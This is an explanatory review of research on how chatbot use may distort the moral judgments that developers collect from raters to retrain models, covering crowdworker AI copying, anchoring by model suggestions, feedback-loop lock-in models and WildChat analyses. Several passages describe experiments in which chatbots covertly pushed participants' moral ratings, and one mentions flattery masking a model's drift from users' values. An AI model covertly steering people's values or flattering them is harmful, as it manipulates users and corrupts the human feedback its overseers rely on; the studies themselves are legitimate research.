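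To test how this instability affects training, the researchers built a Bradley-Terry model for each person. These models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points, but GPT-2 predicted every group worse than the individual models did. Part of the difference is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer to a pair one time in five, no model can predict more than about 80 per cent of their answers to it. For the most unstable group, a model trained on one session also tended to get worse as the test questions moved further from that session in time, which happened for three of the four starting sessions.

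The choices do not show why people changed. Many of the steadier participants relied more and more on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they really thought, in which case a developer should use their later answers, or they may have been tired and cutting corners, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect reasons as well. But when the researchers asked the people who finished all five sessions how they had decided, the steadiest participants tended to name more facts than their choices suggested they had used.

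The study is limited because the patients were imaginary, the raters were not doctors, and few moral opinions shift much in a week. It is most useful for measuring how much answers vary when there has been little time for anything to change.

### Reading a difference between two rounds

Suppose a developer asks 100 raters about the daughter and her father, and 70 choose answer A, that she may refuse to take him in. A year later the developer asks 100 different raters, and 75 choose A. The standard error of a proportion p among n raters is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.6 points for the first round and 4.3 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(4.6² + 4.3²), or 6.3 points, which gives a 95 per cent margin of about ±12 points. The 5-point rise could therefore easily be chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 70 to 75 per cent, the developer would need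 about 1,250 raters in each round, whereas most comparisons in the InstructGPT data had only one rater.

Asking the same 100 people again removes the chance variation in who was picked, but people still answer inconsistently. If each answer independently differs from the rater's usual one 6 to 20 per cent of the time, between 11 and 32 of the 100 will answer differently in the second round without having changed their views. These switches go in both directions and partly cancel, but they would still produce a net shift of five or more raters, in either direction, about 18 per cent of the time at the 6 per cent rate and 43 per cent at the 20 per cent rate.

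Gallup's early readings on same-sex marriage show how badly two rounds of polling can mislead. Support was 39 per cent in June 2003 and 28 per cent in March 2005, which looks like a sharp decline. Six weeks later support was 39 per cent again, and a long rise followed.

The form of a survey question can change the results more than several years of moral change. Gallup asks whether divorce is morally acceptable or morally wrong, and records "not a moral issue" only when someone volunteers it. In 2025, 75 per cent called divorce acceptable. In March of that year, the Pew Research Center (2026), which offered "not a moral issue" as a third option, found that 31 per cent called divorce acceptable, 23 per cent called it wrong and 45 per cent said it was not a moral issue. Pew's "acceptable" and "not a moral issue" answers add up to 76 per cent, almost the same as Gallup's figure. If a developer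 added the third option between rounds of rating, approval of divorce would appear to fall sharply even if raters' views had stayed the same.

Changing the raters can have a similar effect. In Gallup's 2026 figures, 87 per cent of Democrats, 67 per cent of independents and 37 per cent of Republicans support same-sex marriage. A pool that is 50 per cent Democrats, 30 per cent independents and 20 per cent Republicans would show 71 per cent support. If the next pool were 30 per cent Democrats, 30 per cent independents and 40 per cent Republicans, support would be 61 per cent, even though nobody had changed their mind. Returning to the same raters does not fully prevent this, because some drop out and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Most of the kidney study's participants dropped out.

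A developer can control for much of this by keeping the wording fixed, recording who the raters are, and repeating some cases within a session to measure how often people contradict themselves. A third round of judgments also helps, because temporary switches tend to reverse. A change that remains after all these checks is probably a lasting change in what people think, but the checks can't rule out that chatbots caused it.

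## How AI influence enters newly collected judgments

A developer who finds a lasting change between two rounds of ratings still has to work out whether chatbots helped cause it. This requires checking each step, from recruiting raters to releasing the retrained model, for ways a model's leanings could affect the ratings.

### One round of refreshing

Suppose a developer refreshes its moral ratings every year. It recruits a few hundred raters, perhaps through Prolific, a website where researchers and companies pay people to answer surveys and label data. It shows each rater a set of cases, including the daughter's question with answer A (she may refuse to take her father in) and answer B (she should take him in). Raters pick an answer to each case and sometimes write a reason. The developer pools the choices, updates the reward model and uses it to train the chatbot. After the new version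 is released, millions of people ask it for advice, including some who will be raters the following year.

Raters can submit a chatbot's answer as their own, see a model's suggestion next to the case in the developer's software, or judge for themselves with opinions that earlier chatbot conversations have changed. The developer can forbid chatbots during the task and remove the suggestions, but cannot undo the effects of earlier conversations. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle in data labelling generally. How far the influence builds up over many rounds depends partly on its size in one round, which experiments have begun to measure.

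### Raters who let a chatbot answer

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 Americans to answer a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They gave the same five-minute version to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small paid tasks. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted as many times as there were open questions, and anyone who admitted using AI. These rules flagged four of the Prolific group (8 per cent) and 41 of the MTurk group (83.7 per cent).

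These are suspected cases, because the researchers could not see what people did outside the survey page. The answers suggest that the flags caught some real AI use. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 people flagged in the four versions that allowed pasting named a scientist, six of them Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 people. The MTurk figure may also include organised fraud, since about 41 per cent of that group had closely related internet addresses, while no one on Prolific did. The Prolific figure is uncertain because it is based on four cases among 50 people, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 2 and 19 per cent.

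Other evidence on Prolific is reassuring. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study that compared laypeople, law students, lawyers and language models, recruited about 500 people there, and an AI-text detector classified all their comments as human-written. It also cites an experiment by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98 per cent of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with only 17 per cent of AI agents. That check catches software that fills in surveys by itself, but it would not catch a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot for an opinion.

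Even a rate of 8 per cent could matter on a closely divided question. Suppose the chatbot always chooses answer A. If 70 per cent of the people who judge for themselves also choose A, the copied answers raise the total only to 72.4 per cent. If 47 per cent of them choose A, the total rises to 51.2 per cent, and training then favours A instead of B. At the MTurk rate, 70 per cent would appear as 95 per cent.

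This calculation assumes that raters use chatbots as often for choices as for written answers. They probably don't, because clicking on A takes less effort than asking a chatbot. Xu and Malkin found that flagged participants also answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from everyone else, and were more comfortable, for example, with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. The chatbot may have chosen those answers, or the participants may have clicked carelessly. Carelessness seems likely for some, since only 67 per cent of flagged participants passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91 per cent of the others, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly. Random clicking would pull the result towards an even split, so a true 70 per cent would become 68.4 per cent if 8 per cent of raters clicked at random.

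Text detectors can't show whether a clicked answer came from a chatbot, because a rater's own "A" looks the same as a chatbot's. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing raters with one another instead. The developer has a chatbot answer the cases and groups them by its answer. Among the cases where the chatbot chose A, a rater gains a point for matching another rater's answer to the same case and loses a point for matching that rater's answer to a different case.

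Suppose raters choose A in 70 per cent of these cases. A rater who copies the chatbot chooses A every time, so they match another rater 70 per cent of the time whether the two judge the same case or different ones, and their average score is zero. A careful rater might match another on 73 per cent of the same cases, which is how often the InstructGPT labelers agreed. On different cases, two careful raters match only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so the careful rater's average score is 0.73 − 0.58 = 0.15.

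Zhang and colleagues checked the method's assumptions on two sets of subjective labels with five language models. The main assumption, that people agree with one another more than the chatbot's answers alone would predict, held when the developer and the cheating raters used the same model. The method can catch raters who copy the chatbot or click at random, but catching a rater who thinks about a case and then mixes in the chatbot's answer may require cases with known answers, which moral questions rarely have. The method would also give a score of zero to a rater who sincerely agreed with the chatbot on every case, so a developer who removed all low-scoring raters could exclude honest people because their views matched the model's.

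Attempts to prevent AI use have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to promise not to use AI, they flagged none of them for using it, though the fall from four cases to none could be chance. On MTurk, at least 27.5 per cent of participants were still suspected of using AI when copy and paste was blocked, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin also tested AI agents that operate a web browser. Google's Gemini agent never completed the survey, and Anthropic's Claude agent always declined when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent completed that version in 7 of 30 attempts, but each time it chose the option saying it could not guarantee that it would avoid AI. These were commercial products with default settings, and a rater determined to cheat could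 use a tool with fewer safeguards.

Researchers often rely on their own judgment to detect AI use in crowdworkers' answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen signs of AI use. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the others may have missed the signs. Respondents chose to take part, so the survey may have attracted people who were already worried about AI use.

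Of the 44 researchers who had seen signs of AI use, 28 had relied on unusually fast answers to detect it. But Xu and Malkin found that flagged participants tended to take longer, a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference could be due to chance. Filtering out fast answers could therefore miss many flagged participants. More than half of the 44 removed suspected answers, but six had kept some without marking them. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey about AI use.

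Raters' use of chatbots complicates Keswani and colleagues' advice to collect reasons as well as choices. Raters may be more tempted to use a chatbot when they have to write a reason, but a developer can also spot a pasted reason more easily than a copied choice.

### Suggestions on the rater's screen

Developers sometimes show raters a model's answer and ask them to check it, as Jiang and colleagues did for Delphi+.

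*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much such suggestions change people's labels. The study's 410 annotators, recruited on Prolific, made more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotations from group discussions in New York about COVID-19 vaccines and community support. Annotators chose which of 20 themes applied to each quotation, such as mistrust of vaccines or wanting life to return to normal. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

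Annotators who worked alone chose 40 per cent of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When they could see GPT-4's choices, they chose between 81 and 87 per cent of them. The range covers three ways of showing the suggestions. One of these told annotators that the suggestions came from AI, so disclosure did little to reduce their influence. The suggestions also changed the results. Annotators working alone found four quotations in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list found 19.

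Agreement among annotators also rose. All five agreed on 8 per cent of GPT-4's themes when they worked without suggestions, and on 38 per cent when the software had highlighted the themes for them. Agreement rose because everyone had seen the same suggestions, so the increase is not evidence of better data, although developers often treat higher agreement that way.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the annotators' labels, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed themes and wrongly added ones. It scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of those who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were identical in both comparisons. A developer who tested a model's moral answers against raters who had seen its suggestions would see an improvement that came entirely from the raters.

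People may defer less on moral questions, such as what a daughter owes her father, than on choosing themes, such as whether a quotation mentions data. Some people also defer more than others. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports, a task with right answers. When participants had to do extra work to correct a suggestion they had marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. People with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong suggestions than sceptics did, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographic factors did. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

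On the daughter's question, the developer could not tell which suggestions were wrong, so it would not notice that raters who liked AI were accepting wrong ones. The simplest remedy is to show raters no suggestions. Even then, raters who talk with the model before choosing between its replies, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did, may change their minds as they work.

### Opinions that earlier conversations have changed

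Several experiments have tested whether talking with a chatbot changes people's moral judgments. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues had 124 people recruited on Prolific judge 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, the participants discussed each dilemma with a version of GPT-4o and judged it again. For half the participants, the researchers had programmed the model with rule-based principles, such as never deliberately harming an innocent person. For the other half, they had programmed it with outcome-based principles, which favour whatever does the most good overall. Two weeks after that, the participants judged the dilemmas again without a chatbot.

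The researchers measured outcome-based and rule-based thinking separately. In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone produces a large benefit, and in the other ten the benefit is too small to justify the harm. Someone who thinks only about outcomes rejects the harm only when the benefit is small, while someone who follows a rule against harm always rejects it. If a person rejects 9 of the 10 harms with small benefits and 5 of the 10 with large ones, the outcome-based score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The rule-based score is 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or 0.83, which estimates how often the person rejects harm when outcomes do not determine their answer.

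Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. Immediately after the conversations, the group with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking than the other group, and the group with the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.98 higher on outcome-based thinking. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may simply have remembered the arguments about those cases.

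Lyu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 274 Americans, including a control group that used no chatbot, and then asked their opinions on 11 proposed policies, such as compulsory vaccination and legal assisted dying. The rule-based chatbot strengthened rule-based thinking, and people who scored higher on such thinking were less willing to vote for any of the 11 policies. The estimated effect on agreement was at most about half a point on a seven-point scale. These results suggest that a chatbot's influence can reach topics it never mentioned, but the researchers measured the effect only immediately after the conversations and found no such effect for the outcome-based chatbot.

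Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested direct persuasion on 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After rating each event, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four events, the chatbot secretly tried to lower their rating if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below. For the other four, it chatted about harmless subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

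Among the 47 people who completed the follow-up, the average rating of events that the chatbot had tried to excuse fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 after 14 to 16 days. For the 26 people whom the chatbot had also pushed towards stricter judgments, ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the other events hardly changed on average. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the harmless one, so a developer could not rely on raters to report the influence.

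The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift using the events that participants had not discussed. Ratings above 5 for these events did not fall immediately, but they did fall over the next two weeks. The immediate effect of the persuasion therefore looks real, but part of the lower rating at follow-up may reflect ordinary drift. The chatbot had only a weak and inconsistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved, so the size of the influence can depend on which moral question a rater answers.

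AI arguments seem to sway people more when they are unsure of their own judgment. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 130 younger and older adults judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death would save five. After each judgment, they read a counterargument from ChatGPT. About 32 per cent changed sides when the choice was to pull a switch, and 37 per cent when it was to push a man off a footbridge. People were more likely to change if they had been less confident in their first answer or had found it difficult, but general trust in AI and previous experience with chatbots made no detectable difference. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without a counterargument, so some of these reversals were probably ordinary inconsistency of the kind seen in the kidney study.

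These chatbots had instructions to argue for a position. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 200 American adults to chat with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written text. They instructed the chatbots to help participants think but not to recommend anything. Each participant wrote advice on three dilemmas, using AI only for the second. In one dilemma, which resembled the daughter's, a 23-year-old who provides most of the care for a sibling with a learning disability has agreed to rent a home two hours away.

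After each dilemma, participants answered a questionnaire that compares personal priorities, such as success and independence, with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Those who had chatted moved 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal priorities on a six-point scale, relative to those who had read the text. All three chatbots moved people in a similar direction, which matches the individualist lean that Jeripity Venkata measured in chatbot advice. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which most people reached within minutes.

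Even such a brief shift might last long enough to affect a rating. Crowdworkers who talk with a model and then immediately choose between its replies do so when the shift is largest. Rahman and colleagues tested advice and value priorities, not ratings of model answers, so we don't yet know whether the shift changes those ratings.

### Why some effects lasted and others did not

| | Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | Teng and colleagues | *Deflecting the Value Compass* |
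| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot's instructions | Argue from rules or from outcomes | Move the rating up or down | Help people think, recommend nothing |
| Amount of conversation | 20 dilemmas, about 49 exchanges per person | Four five-minute conversations | One conversation of up to ten minutes |
| Later test | Same 20 dilemmas | Same events | New dilemma, general value questions |
| Result | Still present after two weeks | Still present after 14 to 16 days | Gone by the next task |

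The chatbots' instructions are probably part of the explanation. A chatbot that argues for one side gives people reasons they can remember, while one that raises considerations on both sides may only make some values more prominent for a while. The persuaded participants also talked with the chatbot more, and about the same cases the researchers later tested them on.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Rahman and colleagues never asked again about the dilemma participants had discussed, so they could have missed a lasting change of mind on that case. Teng and colleagues asked only about the original events, so they could not show a wider change in values, despite their paper's title. Comparison participants who read a fixed text were still reading AI writing, and if that also changed their judgments, the measured effect of chatting would be too small.

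Small experiments mainly detect large effects, and they tend to overestimate the effects they find. Teng and colleagues chose their sample size assuming a large effect. The study of ordinary chatbots had more participants, but only 50 in each group, so it could have missed a small lasting shift.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A clearer test would assign people to a persuasive or an ordinary chatbot, give both groups the same amount of conversation, and later ask about both the original cases and new ones. The evidence so far shows that a chatbot programmed to change particular moral judgments can do so for at least two weeks, and that ordinary chatbots can shift people's priorities for a few minutes.

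### Months of everyday use

None of these experiments measured how months of ordinary chatbot use affect paid raters' judgments, which is the effect that matters most for refreshed data. The longest study of repeated use here is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. Its 992 participants, recruited through Prolific, talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Some chatbots drew on personal information or earlier conversations, but participants' views of the AI's competence and usefulness, and their feeling of closeness to it, changed mainly with repeated exposure. The study did not measure moral ratings, and because the comparison group also talked to a chatbot, it cannot show how people would have changed without one.

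If people keep growing closer to a chatbot over months, they might follow its advice more readily. Repetition could also turn a temporary shift into a habit of thought, or people could get used to the usual arguments and stop reacting to them. A study of one conversation or one week is too short to establish any of these effects.

A baseline free of AI influence is also hard to find. Teng and colleagues' participants had already used generative AI for an average of about 26 months, so AI may have influenced even their first ratings. A developer could ask raters how often they use chatbots and compare frequent users with people who rarely do. But the two groups will also differ in age, education and work, and any of these could explain a difference in moral opinion. Raters' answers about chatbot use may also be unreliable. All of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using AI for the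 survey, including those whose copying and pasting suggested otherwise.

A stronger study would randomly assign some raters to avoid chatbots for several months, and have everyone judge the same moral cases before and after. It would be expensive, and people might break the rule or hear a chatbot's arguments from friends. It would also need to be much larger than the experiments so far, because detecting a five-point shift takes more than a thousand raters per group when each judges the case once. Repeated ratings from the same people could reduce that number. Even a clear result would not show whether the raters had been misled or had heard a good argument.

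## What happens when models and raters keep learning from each other

The experiments on chatbot influence followed people for a few weeks at most. Directly testing the effects of many yearly rounds of refreshing would take far longer, so the evidence comes mainly from mathematical models, simulations and records of chatbot use. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, the paper that described how users and developers double count each other's views, uses all three.

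### How double counting builds up

Qiu and colleagues imagine N agents, one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as the strength of the daughter's duty to house her father. In every round, each agent gets new private evidence equal to the right answer plus a random error. A person's evidence could come from a month of looking after a parent.

Each agent keeps an estimate and grows more confident in it as evidence accumulates. The AI pools everyone's current beliefs. People see only this pooled view and never hear from one another. They combine it with their own evidence, giving more weight to whichever comes with more confidence.

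Two numbers set how far each side discounts the other. λ1 is the fraction of a person's stated confidence that the AI accepts, and it represents how strongly the developer trains on people's judgments. λ2 is the fraction of the AI's stated confidence that a person accepts. At 1, people take the AI's confidence at face value. At 0.1, they treat it as if it rested on a tenth of the evidence. In each round:

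person's confidence = own evidence so far + λ2 × AI's previous confidence

AI's confidence = own evidence so far + λ1 × sum of people's previous confidence

The double counting happens here, because the AI's confidence already reflects what it learned from this person, who then reports the inflated confidence back to it.

If the AI's confidence rises by one unit, each of the N − 1 people becomes λ2 units more confident in the next round. In the round after that, the AI adds λ1 times each of those increases, so the original unit comes back as (N − 1)λ1λ2 units. If this product is below 1, the returning increase shrinks each time and dies away. If it is above 1, the increase grows exponentially and soon outweighs the real evidence, which arrives at a steady rate. With 101 agents, the threshold is λ1λ2 = 0.01, so small differences in trust can determine which of these happens.

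| λ1 and λ2 (both) | 100 × λ1 × λ2 | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09 | 0.81 | Echoes fade and the group reaches the right answer |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | The group reaches the right answer but is overconfident |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | Each echo is 21 per cent larger than the last, and the group locks in |

Qiu and colleagues checked the threshold with numerical simulations. The group's estimate converged on the truth when the product was 0.9, but settled on a wrong value in all 15 runs when the product was 1.1.

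The wrong value may be close to the right one. In the 0.11 case, each round's evidence has about 9 per cent less influence on the final estimate than the previous round's. The first eight rounds therefore determine about half of the result, and everything after round 50 about 1 per cent. Because 101 agents with independent errors supplied that early evidence, the final estimate's error would typically be only about 3 per cent of the error in a single piece of evidence. But later evidence can't correct it. If the right answer changed in round 60, for example because good care homes became affordable, the group's estimate would hardly change.

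The threshold also depends on how trust changes with group size. If λ2 is 0.1 and the AI learns from a million people, λ1 needs to be only slightly above 0.00001 for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues argue that trust shrinks as groups grow, since a poll of 5 million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averages people's views, λ1 is 1/(N − 1), and the product equals λ2 for any group size. Lock-in then requires people to give the AI's view more weight than its stated confidence justifies. A reward model is closer to this averaging case, because a 70% preference produces the same Bradley-Terry gap among 100 raters as among 100,000. But further training pushes a chatbot towards the majority's answer, so it may sound more certain than its raters were.

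### What the threshold implies for old and new data

The strongest theoretical argument for frozen data is that training only on it makes λ1 zero for all new judgments. The product is then zero however much people trust the AI, so the amplification disappears.

A developer who refreshes can also stay below the threshold by choosing how much weight to give each rater. In an extension of the model, Qiu and colleagues let trust vary from person to person, and the threshold then applies to the sum of λ1 × λ2 over everyone. Suppose 50 raters use chatbots heavily and have a λ2 of 0.2, while 50 hardly use them and have a λ2 of 0.02. If the developer gives everyone a λ1 of 0.1, the sum is 1.1. Halving λ1 for the heavy users lowers the sum to 0.6.

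But people still listen to a frozen model, so it can pull them towards old values. This is an inference, because Qiu and colleagues did not model a frozen AI. In their equations, the pull would fade as people gained experience. If the frozen model's confidence were worth 100 pieces of evidence and people accepted a tenth of it, the model would account for half of a person's belief after ten rounds of experience and a tenth after 90. Someone who faces the daughter's question once in a lifetime would not have enough experience for the pull to fade.

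Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a model at Google DeepMind in which a similar pull persists. At every step, a person's values move a fraction a of the way towards the AI's record of their past values, and a fraction w of the way towards the values that suit present circumstances. Friends and random exploration also affect the person's values. If we leave those out and freeze the AI's record at M while circumstances favour E, the person's values settle at the weighted average (aM + wE)/(a + w). With the paper's default settings, a = 0.1 and w = 0.05, they settle two-thirds of the way from E back to M.

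The Korean figures show the possible effect. The gap was −0.77 in 2007 and is +0.84 now, but a frozen model with the default pull would hold opinion at −0.23. Only 44 per cent would choose answer A (she may refuse) instead of 70, so most people would still choose the other answer, as in 2007. If the pull were a fifth as strong, 59 per cent would choose A. Tomašev and colleagues chose these settings for a simulation and did not estimate them from people, so only the direction of the effect applies here. Their AI also learns about one user, whereas millions share a frozen reward model. An extension of their model comes closer to that case by adding a fixed set of values chosen by the developer, and it also shows a lasting pull that reduces differences between groups.

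People might escape a chatbot's influence by abandoning it when it seems out of date. Tomašev and colleagues assume that use falls as the gap between the user's values and the AI's grows, but they also describe a "trust trap". If the AI has held the user's values in place, the two still agree, so the user has no reason to leave even though both are out of step with the world. Flattery makes the trap harder to leave because it hides the gap. Their equations do not reduce the AI's influence when people use it less, so they may exaggerate the harm from a frozen model that people can see is old.

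### How quickly to refresh

If the AI does keep learning, faster updating works better in Tomašev and colleagues' model. When circumstances drift steadily, a person's values lag (1 + a/s)/w steps behind them, where s is the fraction of the gap that the AI's record closes at each step. At the default settings, a person with no AI is 20 steps behind. The lag grows to 40 steps with an AI that updates at s = 0.1, and to 220 with one that updates at s = 0.01.

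Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, people talk to each other, repeatedly averaging their opinions with those of others they know and with the AI's output, while the AI trains on current opinions. People belong to a majority or a minority group and mostly talk within their own group. Their opinions are judged against the plain average of everyone's original private evidence. Conversation alone misses this average because the majority's views get repeated too often.

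The researchers looked for a weighting of the two groups in the training data that would improve on conversation alone at every degree of separation in a given range and every level of reliance on the AI. When the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, essentially no weighting does this, because the AI absorbs opinions that its earlier output and the majority's repetition have already shaped, and feeds them back. When it updates slowly, a range of weightings works.

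Their formula also supports using pre-AI data. As updating slows towards zero, the final consensus approaches the average of people's pre-AI opinions, using the developer's weights. If the developer sampled the two groups in proportion to their size, that average equals the standard of success.

The two models give different results because they assume different sources of new information. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, each person receives evidence once, at the start, and the truth never changes. Later opinions therefore contain nothing new, and there is little to gain from collecting them quickly. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, circumstances keep changing and people keep learning from them, so an old record gets steadily worse. The daughter's question resembles this second case in a country where pensions, care homes and women's employment are changing. The question of whether a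 person may torture a cat in secret is closer to the first case, so a developer loses little by leaving those ratings alone for a long time.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, learning depends on how much weight each group gets in training as well as on how fast the AI is updated. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, its proportional share of the training weight is 67 per cent, and any share above 80 per cent makes learning worse than having no AI. Extra weight on the minority helps only when the groups are moderately separate. If they mix freely, it overcorrects, and if they hardly mix, it amplifies the minority's errors. Separate AI systems, each trained on the people with first-hand knowledge of one topic, improve learning at any updating speed, as long as those people also rely on their system more than others do. For the daughter's question, a developer might train one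 system on the judgments of people who have cared for a parent or received such care.

### Simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also replaced the equations with language models. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 members of the public and an authority they consulted. The simulated public's starting opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. The four topics were whether public debate has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the Citizens United ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court.

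In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and gave its own view, and the agents then revised theirs. A larger model scored every opinion from 0 to 1, with the ends representing two extreme positions. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, agents began in two opposed camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were near 0.9. The same pattern appeared in eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

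The instructions made some of this convergence likely. They told agents that the authority had expertise on the topic, and in the published examples the agents' trust in it ranged from slightly to moderately high. Agents also had to take an "unambiguous stance" and could not answer that the issue was complex, so a person who thought the daughter's case depended on her brothers would have had to pick a side. In the formal model, new evidence keeps a low-trust group on course, but none arrived during the run.

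The extreme outcomes also don't match the equations, under which a group would end near the average of its early evidence. In another version of the simulation, agents who updated by a fixed mathematical rule started with an average belief of 0.5 that Barack Obama was a good president and ended at 0.89. The language model playing the authority probably had its own leaning, which the loop then spread. Chatbots' individualist leaning on family questions could spread in the same way.

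Qiu and colleagues report a failed earlier design in which simulated users asked a tutor questions and edited a shared list of 100 statements. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the list, research integrity in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. The takeover no longer happened when the researchers stopped cutting the list back to 100 items, so they concluded that the cut had caused it and discarded the design.

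### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in 837,989 WildChat conversations, in which 167,062 users talked to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 through a separate website over about a year. They could not observe users' beliefs, so they measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, on the theory that lock-in begins with a loss of variety.

A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and a clustering program arranged them in a tree that runs from broad groups to specific ideas. To measure variety, the researchers took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest group that contained both. The score is 1 if that group is typically the whole tree, and 0.5 if it typically contains about 2,300 concepts, the square root of 5.4 million. The main analysis kept only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely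 related to morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, the variety of these value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers included concepts of every kind, variety fell for both models. They suggest that users may have moved specialised work from one model to the other, but acknowledge that this would not explain the difference on value-laden concepts. If chatbots in general narrowed people's moral thinking, the variety of value-laden concepts should have fallen for both models.

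The researchers also tested whether variety began falling faster when the website switched to a new version of a model. They used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in the slope of a trend. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) explains the usual version, in which a policy formula changes slope at a known point. For example, suppose unemployment benefit rises with past earnings up to a cap. If the relationship between past earnings and the time people take to find work also changes slope exactly at the cap, the benefit is probably the reason, because people who earned just below and just above the cap are otherwise alike.

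Qiu and colleagues used time in place of earnings and the switch date in place of the cap. They fitted one curve to the period before each switch and another to the period after, then compared the slopes where the curves met. For value-laden concepts, the trend turned downward at all three switches with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo.

Using time in this way removes the method's main advantage. People on either side of an earnings cap live through the same months, but all of WildChat's users pass a switch date together, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the new version. *Regression discontinuity design in perinatal epidemiology and birth cohort research* (2022) describes designs based on calendar time as very similar to a simple before-and-after comparison. A school term that started in the same week, or a news story that everyone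 asked about, could change the slope of the trend. A gradual change in users' habits could also appear as a sudden one in the fitted curves.

Qiu and colleagues reply that they used the dates on which the website changed versions, which usually came later than OpenAI's releases and did not coincide with competitors' launches. They also followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, controlling for time, language and several other factors. Variety fell after version changes on all six measures they tried, but the fall was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about 7 times in 100.

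Even a real drop in the variety of messages would be hard to interpret. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and if it is better at essay questions, people may ask it more of them. The hypothesis is that the drop happens because the new version learned from more recent human opinions, but the analysis cannot separate that cause from other improvements. Messages can also become less varied while moral views stay as varied as before. If many users' parents grew old in the same year, questions about eldercare would crowd out other topics without anyone changing their mind about it.

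Some of the traffic came from software. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations, about 12 per cent, because each began with the same text as many others. Their hypothesis had stronger support when those conversations were left in, and any automated messages they missed would probably also make the support look stronger. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that shared templates make up 39 per cent of a later and much larger release of WildChat, and limited its main analysis to data from before September 2024, when automated use surged. The data Qiu and colleagues used avoids that surge, but anyone repeating their test on the larger release would have to account for it.

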